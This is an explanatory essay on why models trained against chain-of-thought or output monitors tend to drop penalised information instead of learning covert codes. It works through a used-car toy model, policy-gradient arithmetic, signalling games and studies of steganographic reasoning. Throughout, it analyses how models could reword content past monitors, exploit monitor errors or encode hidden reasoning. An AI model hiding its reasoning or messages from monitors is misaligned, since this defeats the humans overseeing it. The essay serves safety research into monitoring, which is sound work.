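# Why training often makes AI models drop forbidden information instead of hiding it

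## What can training do with information a model is penalised for stating?

Steganography means hiding information in an innocent-looking message so that an observer does not notice it. In AI safety, the worry is that language models could learn to do this. Developers oversee these models partly by reading what they write, and a model that hid content in ordinary prose would defeat that oversight. A model could learn to do so without anyone intending it. If training rewards a model for a task that depends on some piece of information, but penalises it for stating that information, the model could get the reward and avoid the penalty by passing the information on secretly. Some models have learned to do this. Surprisingly, many others stop conveying the information and get worse at the task, even though hiding it would have earned more reward.

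### A used car with a history

In a simple example, one language model, the sender, reads a used car's inspection report and writes a short description of the car. The report records whether the car has been in a crash, and half the cars have. A second model, the receiver, sees only the description and decides whether to buy. During training, both models get a reward of 1 when the receiver declines a crashed car or buys an undamaged one, and 0 otherwise. A monitor also reads each description and subtracts 1 from the reward whenever it finds the crash history stated, whether or not the car has crashed.

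One language model can fill both roles by reading the inspection report, reasoning in writing and then deciding. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is in effect the model's notes to itself, and a monitor can penalise those notes just as it penalises the description.

The monitor may be as simple as a regex that searches the text for fixed strings, such as "crash" or "accident". It may also be a second language model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to check another's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, which means collecting reward through a flaw in the task.

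### How the reward reaches the model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model produces an output, a scoring rule attaches a number to it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. Language-model developers mostly use policy gradient methods for this. The "policy", written π, is just the model under training, and the basic update moves the weights in the direction

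R(z) · ∇ log π(z | x)

where x is the input, z is the text the model happened to produce, and R(z) is the reward that text earned. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make z likelier, so a text that earned twice as much gets twice the push. Practical versions first subtract an average reward, which makes below-average texts less likely.

This formula includes only text that the model produced. A wording that would earn a perfect score has no effect on the weights if the model never produces it. Exploration, which means sampling outputs that the model is still unlikely to produce, is therefore important.

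The car example has a sparse reward: one number arrives at the end, for the decision, and nothing tells the sender which of its words helped. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, describe a realistic signal as one bit per episode, an episode being one complete attempt. A dense reward gives credit or blame along the way. The two kinds can sit side by side. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, write the total as

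r = r_task − p_CoT

where the task reward r_task depends on the final answer alone, while the penalty p_CoT on the chain of thought can fall on each forbidden string at the point where it occurs. Training of that sort carries precise information about what to stop writing and very little about what to write instead.

Developers often also subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that these training methods are powerful enough to change a model too much, which makes it perform worse outside the situations it trained on. The KL penalty applies to any new habit of wording, though it may be small. Suppose the sender already opens with the tyres in half its descriptions, whatever the car.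 Tying that choice strictly to the crash history produces a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. At a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which Skaf and colleagues used in two of their tasks, the deduction is less than a thousandth of a point. At 0.2, their starting value in another task, it would be about 0.14, still well below the half point that the information is worth to the receiver.

The result also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to find some solutions sooner than others, even when they fit the reward equally well. As a comparison, Roger's *Some negative steganography results* (2023) notes that neural networks can learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but learn linear functions, which only add up weighted inputs, far more easily.

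### Where the sender can end up

The sender may keep disclosing the information. In the car example, saying "This car was in a crash" leads to a correct decision but is penalised every time. The penalty of 1 outweighs the half point gained by disclosing, so disclosure should become less common with training. It is likely to persist if the penalty is small or the monitor seldom catches the sentence.

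Dropping means the sender stops conveying the fact in any form. The description covers mileage and upholstery, the monitor finds nothing to penalise, and the receiver has to guess, and is right half the time. A model whose chain of thought is penalised can drop content more crudely by writing no reasoning at all. Skaf and colleagues call a chain of thought vacuous when it does nothing to help the model perform the task.

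The sender can also reword the information. "Front panels replaced after an impact" contains none of the strings on the regex monitor's list, and any human buyer would understand it. The receiver needs to learn almost nothing, since it already knows what the phrase means. In Skaf and colleagues' arithmetic task, the model switched to another familiar symbol or word each time the list of banned multiplication terms grew.

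A covert code works only if the sender and receiver both learn it. For example, a sender describing a car might mention the tyres first if the car has crashed and the paint first if it has not. Both openings are ordinary, and neither tells the receiver anything about a crash until the receiver has learned to connect the two.

A model can internalise its reasoning about a fact only if the fact is in its own input. The receiver is not given the inspection report, so any information it gets about the crash must come through the description. If a single model does both jobs, it can write about tyres while internally going from "crash" to "decline". Skaf and colleagues define internalised reasoning along these lines, as computation that happens while the model writes but whose result is not carried by its choice of words. This may be what is happening when forbidden words vanish from a chain of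 thought and accuracy holds up, so that pattern alone does not establish that the model is using a code.

A monitor that is itself a language model makes mistakes, and training favours the text it wrongly passes. This can let a model defeat the monitor without using a code or internal reasoning. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) describes models that were trained on a joint task and monitor reward and learned to write benign-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. In the car example, the monitor would wrongly pass a description that still conveyed the crash to a careful reader.

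### Recognising a hidden message

Skaf and colleagues propose calling a chain of thought steganographic, relative to a given monitor, if the monitor fails to detect the reasoning and the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning that the model uses the specific tokens to solve the task. Dropping and internalising both fail the second condition. Researchers can test that condition by changing "tyres first" to "paint first" and seeing whether the decision flips. When Skaf and colleagues ran a similar test on a code that their model had learned, accuracy fell almost to chance.

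Finding the right values encoded in the text doesn't show that the model used the text to compute them. Schulz and colleagues point out that the model might work out a result silently and then write it down in encoded form.

Because the test is relative to a given monitor, the reworded sentence about front panels passes both parts when the monitor is a regex, although nobody would call the sentence secret. Schulz and colleagues reserve the narrower term "steganographic reasoning" for text that appears to reason about one topic while the model uses it to reason about another. One of Skaf and colleagues' models replaced "Heads" and "Tails" with single letters. On Schulz and colleagues' account, this is encoded reasoning, which may be illegible but isn't disguised as innocent text. They also separate both from steganographic messaging, in which a model hides a value it already has and computes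 nothing in the hidden format, as in the two-model car example.

This disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how we interpret the evidence, because a model that replaces a banned word with a single letter has learned much less than one that hides a calculation in an unrelated essay.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the yes-or-no test with a quantity. Older definitions compare a suspect message with a known distribution of innocent ones. For a model's reasoning that is circular, they argue, since collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples hide something. They look instead at what the message lets different readers do. One reader is the receiver. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. For each reader,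 take the best expected score with the message Z and subtract the best expected score without it. This gives I_rec for the receiver and I_sen for the sentinel, both measured on some target Y, here the right decision about the car. The steganographic gap is the difference:

Δ_steg(Z) = I_rec(Z→Y) − I_sen(Z→Y)

When the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. Dividing it by I_rec gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1, which is meaningful only if the message helps the receiver. The values below are for an idealised version of the car example, where both readers score 50% without the description.

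| What the sender does | Receiver's accuracy with the description | Sentinel's accuracy with the description | Steganographic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Drops | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Rewords | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Uses a covert code | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Rewording evades the regex monitor but has a gap of zero, so the two definitions disagree about it. Anwar and colleagues tested a similar case. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from its own summary, with a penalty for naming nationality. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always approved. The model learned to write negatively about English applicants and favourably about Welsh ones, and it predicted about 90% of decisions correctly, compared with 70% for the genuine rule about income and expenses.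 An untrained copy reading the same summaries did just as well, so there was no positive gap. A reader's comment under *NEST*, a forum post on encoded reasoning, had objected to calling an earlier version of this experiment steganography, because a negative tone is legible. That reason seems mistaken, since good steganographic text is also legible, but the conclusion agrees with the measurement.

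The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. When Anwar and colleagues trained models to reason about coin flips in codewords, the normalised gap reached 0.92 against a sentinel that had never trained on codewords, but only 0.29 against one that knew half of them. A weak sentinel can produce a negative gap because it has more to gain from the message than the other reader. Measuring the gap also requires replaying the message to both readers and observing its effect fairly soon, so the measurement would miss a hidden instruction that matters only months later.

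### The puzzle

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, set out the incentive to hide in general form. Let an agent's objective J be the sum of a goal g, such as buying the right cars, and a term h for the conditions attached to it, such as not mentioning crashes. If coordinating helps with the goal equally whether it is open or secret, and only open coordination brings a punishment, then

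J(secret) > J(regular) > J(open)

The two conditions are enough to make secrecy the highest-scoring option. To rank dropping the information above disclosing it, we must also assume that the punishment exceeds the gain from coordinating. It does in the car example, where a perfect code earns 1 per car, dropping the information earns 0.5 on average, and disclosing it earns 0. The argument doesn't require an intention to deceive, since optimisation towards a badly specified objective would be enough.

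Models often don't develop codes even when researchers set up such a reward. *Some negative steganography results* reports two failed attempts to train a hidden one-bit signal, much like the crash history. Skaf and colleagues did obtain codes, but in their coin-flip task only one of three runs reached the highest reward, after extensive tuning to encourage exploration. Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

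Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons for that absence. Current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn even under pressure. Weak pressure could well explain the absence in production models, but it cannot explain the failed experiments, in which the researchers deliberately applied pressure and the higher-reward solution was available throughout.

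So the difficulty probably lies in the learning. The sender and receiver may almost never find enough of a code by chance for a sparse reward to strengthen it. Or networks may learn to leave a subject out more readily than they learn to tie it to an arbitrary choice of wording, whatever the reward. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to start training with a pair of models that already have a faint link between crashes and tyres. If the obstacle is exploration, the reward should be able to strengthen that link into a full code, but if it is inductive bias, the models should still tend to drop the information first.

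## Why does a partly learned covert code earn almost no reward?

A covert code earns reward only when the sender and receiver both use it. If the sender opens the description of every crashed car with the tyres but the receiver ignores openings, the receiver is still guessing. Declining every car whose description opens with the tyres doesn't help the receiver either if the sender picks its openings at random. The gain depends on the strengths of the two habits multiplied together, so while both are weak, the models earn almost the same reward as they would by guessing. A small calculation on the used-car example shows that this nearly flat reward only delays a code, and that something else has to go wrong for training to miss the code altogether.

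### The car example in numbers

Let x be the extent to which the sender's opening depends on the crash history. At x = 0 the sender opens with the tyres half the time, whatever the car. At x = 1 it opens with the tyres for every crashed car and with the paint for every undamaged one. In between, the chance of a tyres-first description is (1 + x)/2 for a crashed car and (1 − x)/2 for an undamaged one. Let y be the extent to which the receiver relies on the opening, so that it declines with probability (1 + y)/2 after "tyres first" and (1 − y)/2 after "paint first". Negative values describe the mirror-image code, in which the paint means a crash. Averaging over both kinds of car and both openings gives

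accuracy = 1/2 + xy/2

If x and y are both 0.1, the receiver is right 50.5% of the time. If both are 0.5, it is right 62.5% of the time, so two half-learned habits produce only a quarter of the possible gain. If the sender is perfect but the receiver ignores the signal, accuracy is 50%.

Training follows slopes, which measure how much the reward changes when one quantity changes slightly. The slope for x is y/2 and the slope for y is x/2, so both slopes are 0 at the uninformative point, where x and y are both 0. This point is called a saddle because the reward rises if x and y move away from zero in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. If only one of them moves, the reward stays the same.

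Disclosure behaves quite differently. Let q be the probability that the sender states the crash history openly. An open statement guarantees a correct decision, worth 1, and costs a penalty of 1. If the openings carry nothing, the average reward is

1/2 + q/2 − q = 1/2 − q/2

The slope is −1/2 at every value of q, so each reduction in disclosure raises the reward immediately, without the receiver having to learn anything. A fully learned code would earn more than dropping the subject, but at the starting point only dropping the subject has a slope that training can follow.

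Disclosure also slows learning of the code directly. While the sender still states the fact in a share q of its descriptions, the opening can matter only in the rest, so both of the code's slopes are multiplied by 1 − q.

### How noise hides a small slope

A training algorithm has to estimate these slopes from sampled episodes, and each episode gives very little information about them. Near the uninformative point, a policy gradient update that subtracts the average reward moves x up or down by 1/2, before scaling by the learning rate. If y is 0.01, x moves up 50.5% of the time and down 49.5% of the time. The average move is 0.005 upward, and the typical deviation from that average is about 0.5, a hundred times larger.

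Averaging over N episodes divides the noise by the square root of N, so the noise falls to the size of the signal after about 10,000 episodes, or about 1/y² in general. For dropping the information, the same calculation gives about two episodes when the sender discloses it half the time.

Almost all of these episodes are needed at the beginning. Once y reaches 0.1, a hundred episodes are enough, and at 0.5 it takes four. This is why an initial correlation, a faint link that exists before training, helps so much. It lets the models skip the stage that needs the most episodes.

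### Flatness delays a code

In the toy model, the slope is exactly zero only at a single point, and real models don't start exactly there. Forum discussions often claim that a covert code can never be learned because gradient descent would have to invent a lock and its key at the same moment. The toy model doesn't support the claim in that form.

Suppose each quantity changes at a rate equal to its slope, without noise, so that a slope of 1 moves it by 1 per time unit. If x and y both start at 0.01, each grows in proportion to its size, as 0.01·e^(t/2), and reaches 1 after 2·ln(100), or about 9 time units. Disclosure falls from 100% to zero in 2 time units. If disclosure starts at 100%, its effect on the code's slopes makes the code take roughly one time unit longer to learn.

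So a noise-free learner would drop the crash history first, spend a long time with accuracy close to chance, and then learn the code. After 5 of the 9 units, its accuracy would be only 50.7%. A researcher who stopped there would report that no code had developed.

A more complicated code takes far longer to learn. Suppose "tyres first" means a crash if the description ends with the price, but no crash if it ends with the mileage. The sender has to tie its opening to the crash history, to an extent x₁, and also settle on one kind of ending, to an extent x₂. The gain becomes y·x₁·x₂/2. Near the start, the slope in each variable is proportional to the product of the other two, which are both small, so growth from 0.01 takes about 200 units.

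| Starting strength of every habit | Time to a full code, one wording choice | Time to a full code, two combined choices | Episodes before signal equals noise, one choice | Episodes before signal equals noise, two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 18 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 198 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 1,998 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

For a single choice, starting ten times closer to zero adds less than five time units, a minor delay, but it multiplies the number of episodes needed by a hundred. For simple codes, noise therefore matters much more than flatness, and a training run with a fixed budget can end before the code emerges from the noise.

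### When training pulls the code back

Training can also penalize the models for departing from their default behaviour. Suppose the penalty is bx²/2 for the sender and by²/2 for the receiver. If x and y both equal s, the code earns a reward of s²/2 and incurs a total penalty of bs². When b is above 1/2, the penalty exceeds the reward at every nonzero value of s. The uninformative point is then stable, and training pulls any faint code back to zero.

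For small changes, a KL penalty has almost exactly this form, with b equal to the penalty coefficient. Even Skaf and colleagues' starting value of 0.2 is well below the threshold. In the toy model, it would increase the 9 time units to about 15 but would not prevent the model from learning the code. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices random, acts the same way here because the default in the car example is already an even split.

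In this simplest case, the penalty blocks the code only when the full code would earn less than dropping the information. The full code earns 1 − b after the penalty, which falls below the 1/2 from dropping at the same value of b where the penalty starts to block the code. With the two-choice code, the penalty can also block a code that would earn more than dropping. If b = 0.1 on each of its three habits, the complete code would earn 0.85 after the penalty. But when all three habits have strength s, the slope for each is s²/2 − 0.1s, which is negative when s is below 0.2, so training weakens habits that start below that strength.

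### Having no slope and never sampling

In the car example, the sender already uses each opening half the time, so it samples everything the code requires. But no way of using the openings earns more reward than another.

A model can also fail because it never produces a wording that would work immediately. The receiver would understand "front panels replaced after an impact" without training. But if the sender has a one-in-a-million chance of writing that phrase, a run of 100,000 descriptions has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

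These two problems call for different remedies, although discussions of "exploration" often treat them as one. More random sampling makes a rare phrase more likely to turn up. It does much less for a faint code and may harm it. A sender whose openings are more random has a smaller x, so the receiver gains less from using the openings.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis studied this problem in 1969, using a game to explain how words could acquire meanings without anyone agreeing on them beforehand. As *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes it, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Both win if the act suits the state. The signals have no meaning at the start. Without the monitor, the car example is the smallest interesting version of this game,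 with two states, two signals and two acts.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that players can learn a perfect code in this smallest version with a very simple learning rule, if the two states are equally likely. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. Both players then return their balls, and if they won, each adds another of the same kind. The share of rounds that the players win approaches 100% with probability 1, and each of the two possible codes emerges half the time.

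The players learn from one bit per round, as the sender and receiver do in the car example, yet they always reach a full code. The proof depends on the uninformative states being unstable. Random draws keep moving the players off those states, and reinforcement on average moves them further away. So although noise hides the slope, it also keeps x and y from staying at exactly zero.

The theorem is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. It describes what happens after unlimited play and puts no bound on how long the players need. The urns also start nearly empty, so early luck matters a lot. After a single win, x and y both jump from 0 to 1/6. If every urn started with 500 balls of each colour, the same win would move them by about 0.0005. A language model that has trained on a lot of text is more like the fuller urns, since each update changes its behaviour very little. Every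 option also starts with at least one ball, so the players can never lose a signal by failing to sample it, whereas a language model may give some wordings practically no chance.

Larger populations have more trouble agreeing on a code. *Learning to signal* concerns one sender and one receiver, whereas *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) used a similar urn scheme with many communicating agents. When agents picked words with probability proportional to past success, they usually reached agreement much more slowly than under a rule that favoured successful words more heavily, and sometimes they never reached it.

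Codes with more than two meanings can also get stuck halfway. Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff still rises on average, but that the players can settle permanently on a flawed code, in which one signal covers several states while another state has several signals. Skyrms gives an example with three equally likely states in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. The sender uses one signal for two of the states and spreads the other two signals over the third, and the players succeed two thirds of the time. In simulations using replicator dynamics, an evolutionary model in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average, populations ended up with codes like this in 4% to 5% of trials. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, analysed such outcomes mathematically. These results suggest that a model with more than a single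 bit to hide may stay at a partial code and never learn a full one.

### When one answer is usually right

Suppose that only one in ten cars has been in a crash, instead of half. A receiver that buys every car is then right 90% of the time without reading anything. Declining after "tyres first" improves accuracy only if most tyres-first cars have crashed, which requires the sender to use that opening more than nine times as often for crashed cars as for undamaged ones. Until then, any response to the opening lowers accuracy. Near the uninformative point, the receiver's slope is about −0.4, whereas it was zero when half the cars had crashed. The uninformative point is therefore properly stable even without a penalty on changes of behaviour, although a full code would still raise accuracy from 90% to 100%.

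Skyrms makes the same argument about populations. When senders signal at random, a receiver who always picks the act that is more often correct scores 0.9, while one who acts on the signals scores 0.5. In 1996 Skyrms had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but results of this kind led him to withdraw the claim. Argiento and colleagues also report simulations in which the urn players faced unequal odds and the receiver ended up ignoring the signals.

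How unequal do the odds have to be? Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, calculated this for populations in which senders and receivers occasionally switch to a random strategy, at rates ε and δ. With p as the probability of the likelier state, and both rates small, the state without communication is stable when

δ/ε < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²)

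If both sides experiment equally often, the switch comes at p ≈ 0.79. If nine in ten cars are undamaged, receivers must experiment about 1.6 times as often as senders for communication to be certain to emerge, and a ratio of 2 is enough whatever the odds. The receiver's experiments matter more because a sender can only discover that its openings make a difference if someone sometimes reacts to them. When the receiver is too unresponsive, the population can stay silent indefinitely.

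Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues review these results in *Some dynamics of signaling games* and treat sensitivity to small changes as a general property of signalling games. Under the plain evolutionary model, many of the uninformative states are so finely balanced that a little mutation can either stabilise or destroy them. The toy model also warrants caution, because its uninformative point is equally delicate and seemingly minor details can decide which way training goes.

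The receiver's default depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Skyrms notes that a rare state, such as an approaching predator, can still be worth signalling if missing it is harmful enough. If buying a crashed car cost nine times as much as wrongly declining an undamaged one, the receiver would again have no clear default, and the slope against the code would disappear.

### Agents that ignore the channel

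Machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty in the 2010s, when they gave neural networks a message channel with no agreed language and rewarded them for solving tasks together. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a joint exploration problem. The speaker can't learn what to send until the listener reacts to messages, but the listener has no reason to react until the messages carry information.

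They argue that this deadlock can persist even though the slightest use of the channel by one agent gives the other something to learn from. As with the rare crashes, if the listener has one clearly best action without any messages, it should ignore messages that are close to random. They add that entropy bonuses, which researchers often need for exploration, make matters worse by pushing the speaker towards random messages. The b term in the toy model represents this pressure.

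In their first experiment, the speaker saw an image of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The listener saw the symbol and a second digit, and had to name the sum of the two digits. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the best possible average reward was 0.1.

In 50 runs of ordinary training, the two agents never learned to communicate usefully. The researchers then tried two bonuses, separately and together. "Positive signalling" rewarded the speaker for sending different messages in different situations, and "positive listening" rewarded the listener for acting differently after different messages. Neither bonus specified what a message should mean, and most behaviour that maximises them is useless for the task. Even so, the agents learned to communicate in 98% of runs with the signalling bonus, 88% of runs with the listening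 bonus, and all 50 runs with both.

Eccles and colleagues also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel, given the other's current behaviour. Without a bonus, both agents' potential gains stayed low throughout training. With the listening bonus, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling bonus, the order was reversed. This is what we would expect from the formula xy/2, because once a bonus moves one factor away from zero, the reward has a slope in the other factor, and ordinary reward is then enough to train it.

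In the digit task, the ten sums that the listener has to choose between are about equally likely, so it has no strong default answer and little reason to learn to ignore the speaker. The zero out of 50 result therefore suggests that flat rewards and noise, perhaps with some help from the training settings, were enough to prevent communication within the length of the runs.

In another condition, the speaker received a bonus for influencing the listener, and no runs succeeded. The researchers' explanation is that a speaker can maximise its influence on a given listener without its messages depending on what it sees, so in the toy model the bonus does not increase x.

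The result was milder in a longer task, in which two agents searched tunnels for treasure. Only one agent could find the treasure efficiently, and only the other could reach it. In this task, 28% of runs learned to communicate usefully without either bonus, and 94% did with both. Many of the successful runs learned only a partial code, such as reporting on just one tunnel. The joint exploration problem therefore makes communication unreliable but not impossible.

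That 2019 work used small networks trained from scratch, but the problem has also been reported more recently. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) still describes agents that may ignore the channel and act only on their own observations, and it tests a version of the signalling bonus for messages made of continuous numbers. It also notes that learning is more stable if the gradient can pass through the channel from listener to speaker. Ordinary reinforcement learning on text does not allow this.

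### Giving one side the answer

*Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a 2025 MIT student project by Ding, Engels and Yang, comes close to directly testing the two-halves explanation. They trained one small network to send a secret bit to another. Both networks also received a random key bit, and a third network, the adversary, tried to recover the secret from the message alone. The ideal solution is a one-time pad. The sender transmits the XOR of the secret and the key, which looks random to anyone without the key, and the receiver XORs the message with the key to recover the secret.

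The networks often got stuck with the sender transmitting 0 whatever the secret and the key were. The sender had dropped the secret entirely, so the receiver and the adversary both had to guess. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, gave similar results.

When the researchers then preset the receiver by hand to apply XOR, the sender learned to produce the right message, and when they preset the sender instead, the receiver learned to decode it. In the toy model, presetting the receiver amounts to setting y = 1. The sender's slope is then 1/2, the same as the slope that favours dropping the information.

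The difficulty of learning XOR can't fully explain the failure, because each network learned its half once the other half was in place. But XOR is a hard function for networks to learn, and that could have made the joint problem worse, much as the second wording choice does in the toy model.

The experiment differs from language model training in important ways. Ding and colleagues let the gradient pass from the receiver back to the sender, which should make communication easier to learn than a sparse reward would. But they also trained the pair against an adversary that was learning at the same time, and they rounded the messages to 0 or 1, which made the loss surface jagged. They suspect both features caused the failure. The study is therefore good evidence that a two-part code can be learnable one part at a time but not all at once, and weaker evidence about why.

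They also tried the exchange with two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, this time without training. The models received a key and a secret number from 1 to 32, had to choose their own encryption method, and learned after each round only whether the receiver had recovered the number. Two copies of Gemini succeeded about 40% of the time in the first round, or 55% if they could evaluate formulas in Python, and 95% after 20 rounds. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

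The models already knew the same standard methods and were instructed to choose one that the other side would be likely to use, so they were never near the uninformative point. The result shows how much of the joint exploration problem shared knowledge can remove. It is not evidence that encryption emerges under pressure, because the models had to be told to encrypt. In a third experiment, the models had to hide the secret inside ordinary replies, and their success rate fell as the secret got longer.

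### Could a chance link grow into a code?

If the main difficulty is earning any reward at first, luck might overcome it. An argument along these lines appeared on AI safety forums soon after ChatGPT was released. Human raters like short, correct answers, so they discourage a model from writing out its working. Suppose the model is undecided between two answers to a multiplication problem, and a quirk of its weights makes the lower answer slightly likelier if it wrote "a" earlier in the reply, and the higher one slightly likelier if it wrote "an". The model happens to write "a", gives the lower answer and is right, so training reinforces both the use of "a" and its link to the lower answer. As this repeats, commas begin to encode a second distinction, and eventually a harmless-looking preamble contains a couple of dozen bits of hidden working.

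A network's later choices almost always depend at least slightly on its earlier wording, so y is almost never exactly zero. The same network also writes the "a" and reads it, and a single update strengthens both habits, so the model doesn't need to coordinate with a partner. In both the toy model and the urn theorem, faint links can grow when nothing counteracts them.

One lucky answer isn't enough to start the code, though. If "a" is unrelated to which answer is correct, the lower answer will be wrong after "a" about as often as it is right, and the resulting updates cancel once the algorithm subtracts the average reward. The remaining update depends on x, how much more often the model writes "a" when the lower answer is correct. So the model must already have some information about the answer when it chooses the article. According to the argument, spare computation inside the network could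 supply this information. That is plausible, but then the code may not be needed, because later steps in a transformer can read the internal results of earlier steps directly, without relying on the choice of words. A code would help only when the calculation needs more successive steps than the network's layers allow.

A chance link is also as likely to be harmful as helpful. If x is 0.01 and y is −0.008, the model interprets its own hint backwards, and accuracy is slightly lower than with guessing. In the noise-free model, x and y first shrink towards zero. Only their average, 0.001, keeps growing, and a full code takes about 14 time units to appear. For a link of that size, the slope would be distinguishable from the noise only after about a million episodes. The large number of possible wordings supports the argument here, since the strongest of thousands of accidental links will be much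 stronger than the typical one.

The step from one distinction to a private language is the weakest part. If the commas carry a separate bit, that bit has to get through its own flat region, with its own noise. If the meaning of the commas depends on whether the model wrote "a" or "an", the code grows as slowly as in the two-choice example, and even a mild penalty on changes of behaviour can stop it. Hu and colleagues also found that a growing code can settle into an imperfect form and stay there. A chance link could plausibly grow into a one-bit code in a long training run with a light penalty. One of Skaf and colleagues' three coin-flip runs reached the highest reward, which suggests similar odds. A code of two dozen bits would require the same luck many times over, or a suitable code already present in the model before training began.

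## Do neural networks find dropping easier to learn than coding?

A model might fail to learn a code because the reward is weak, but some codes are hard for a neural network to learn even when training shows it exactly what to do. The inductive bias of neural networks is largely a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to settle on simple solutions and learn simple patterns first. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) summarises findings that networks learn functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites similar results for transformers, which typically learn interactions between a few inputs before interactions between many.

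Dropping the crash history is about as simple as a solution can be, because the sender's description no longer depends on the history. A code that ties one opening to one fact is still very simple, but some codes that combine several wording choices are among the hardest functions to teach a network.

### When no single choice carries the message

Suppose that in the two-choice code from the previous section, opening with the paint means the opposite of opening with the tyres, whichever ending follows. The full code is then:

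| Opens with the tyres? | Ends with the mileage? | Has the car crashed? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The car has crashed when exactly one of the first two answers is yes, so crashing is the XOR of those answers. If the four cases are equally common, half of the tyres-first cars and half of the paint-first cars have crashed. The receiver therefore can't do better than chance at telling whether the car has crashed from the opening alone or the ending alone.

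Adding up the evidence doesn't help either. Suppose the receiver gives one score to a tyres opening and another to a mileage ending, and declines the car if the total exceeds a threshold. Together, the two crash rows contain one tyres opening and one mileage ending, and so do the two no-crash rows. The two pairs therefore have the same combined score, so both crash rows can't be above the threshold while both no-crash rows are below it.

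With more than two inputs, XOR becomes parity, which depends on whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the inputs still knows nothing about the answer. A monitor that checked wording choices one at a time would find nothing suspicious in a parity code, but a network learning the code would also get no clues from individual choices.

### How much training reveals about a parity

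*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes an experiment that picked a random subset of the positions in a string of bits and trained a network to tell whether the number of ones at those positions was odd or even. The network was large enough to represent the answer, but its accuracy fell as the strings got longer. It did no better than guessing on strings of around 30 bits, even after a reasonable amount of training.

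Their explanation concerns the gradient, the slope that training follows. Let H be the set of functions that might be the target, and suppose that these functions are uncorrelated with one another, as different parities are. Then

Var(gradient) ≤ G² / |H|

The variance measures how much the gradient differs from one possible target to another, and G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. A string of d bits has 2^d possible parities, so at 30 bits the variance is at most about a billionth of G². The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever bits determine the parity, even in a deeper or wider network.

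This does not prove that training can never learn parity. Abbe and Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the target from gradients on individual inputs. In an earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon wrote that they believed carefully chosen starting weights would make random parities learnable.

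The result also assumes that the learner has to find one particular function. A receiver has to do this if the sender already uses a parity code, but two models learning together can settle on any code that works. If the sender ends every description with the price, the code in the table reduces to a single choice of opening. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a similar shortcut, in which revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves an easier two-bit problem.

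Networks can also learn parities of only a few inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to find the parity of two, three or four unknown positions in strings of up to 30 bits. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded in at least a fifth of its runs, although transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples. The number of training steps grew roughly as n^O(k), a power of the string length n that rises with the number of relevant positions k. In a text with 1,000 either-or wording choices, a receiver would have 1,000 single choices to consider, about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

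In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Identifying two of the three relevant positions doesn't improve accuracy, because a parity over the wrong set is uncorrelated with the correct parity. Even so, Barak and colleagues found steady progress in the weights during the plateau, so, as in the toy model, accuracy near chance doesn't rule out gradual learning. They argue that the networks were not searching at random, because no run finished very early and runs with the same initial weights took similar amounts of time.

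### Functions that depend on every word

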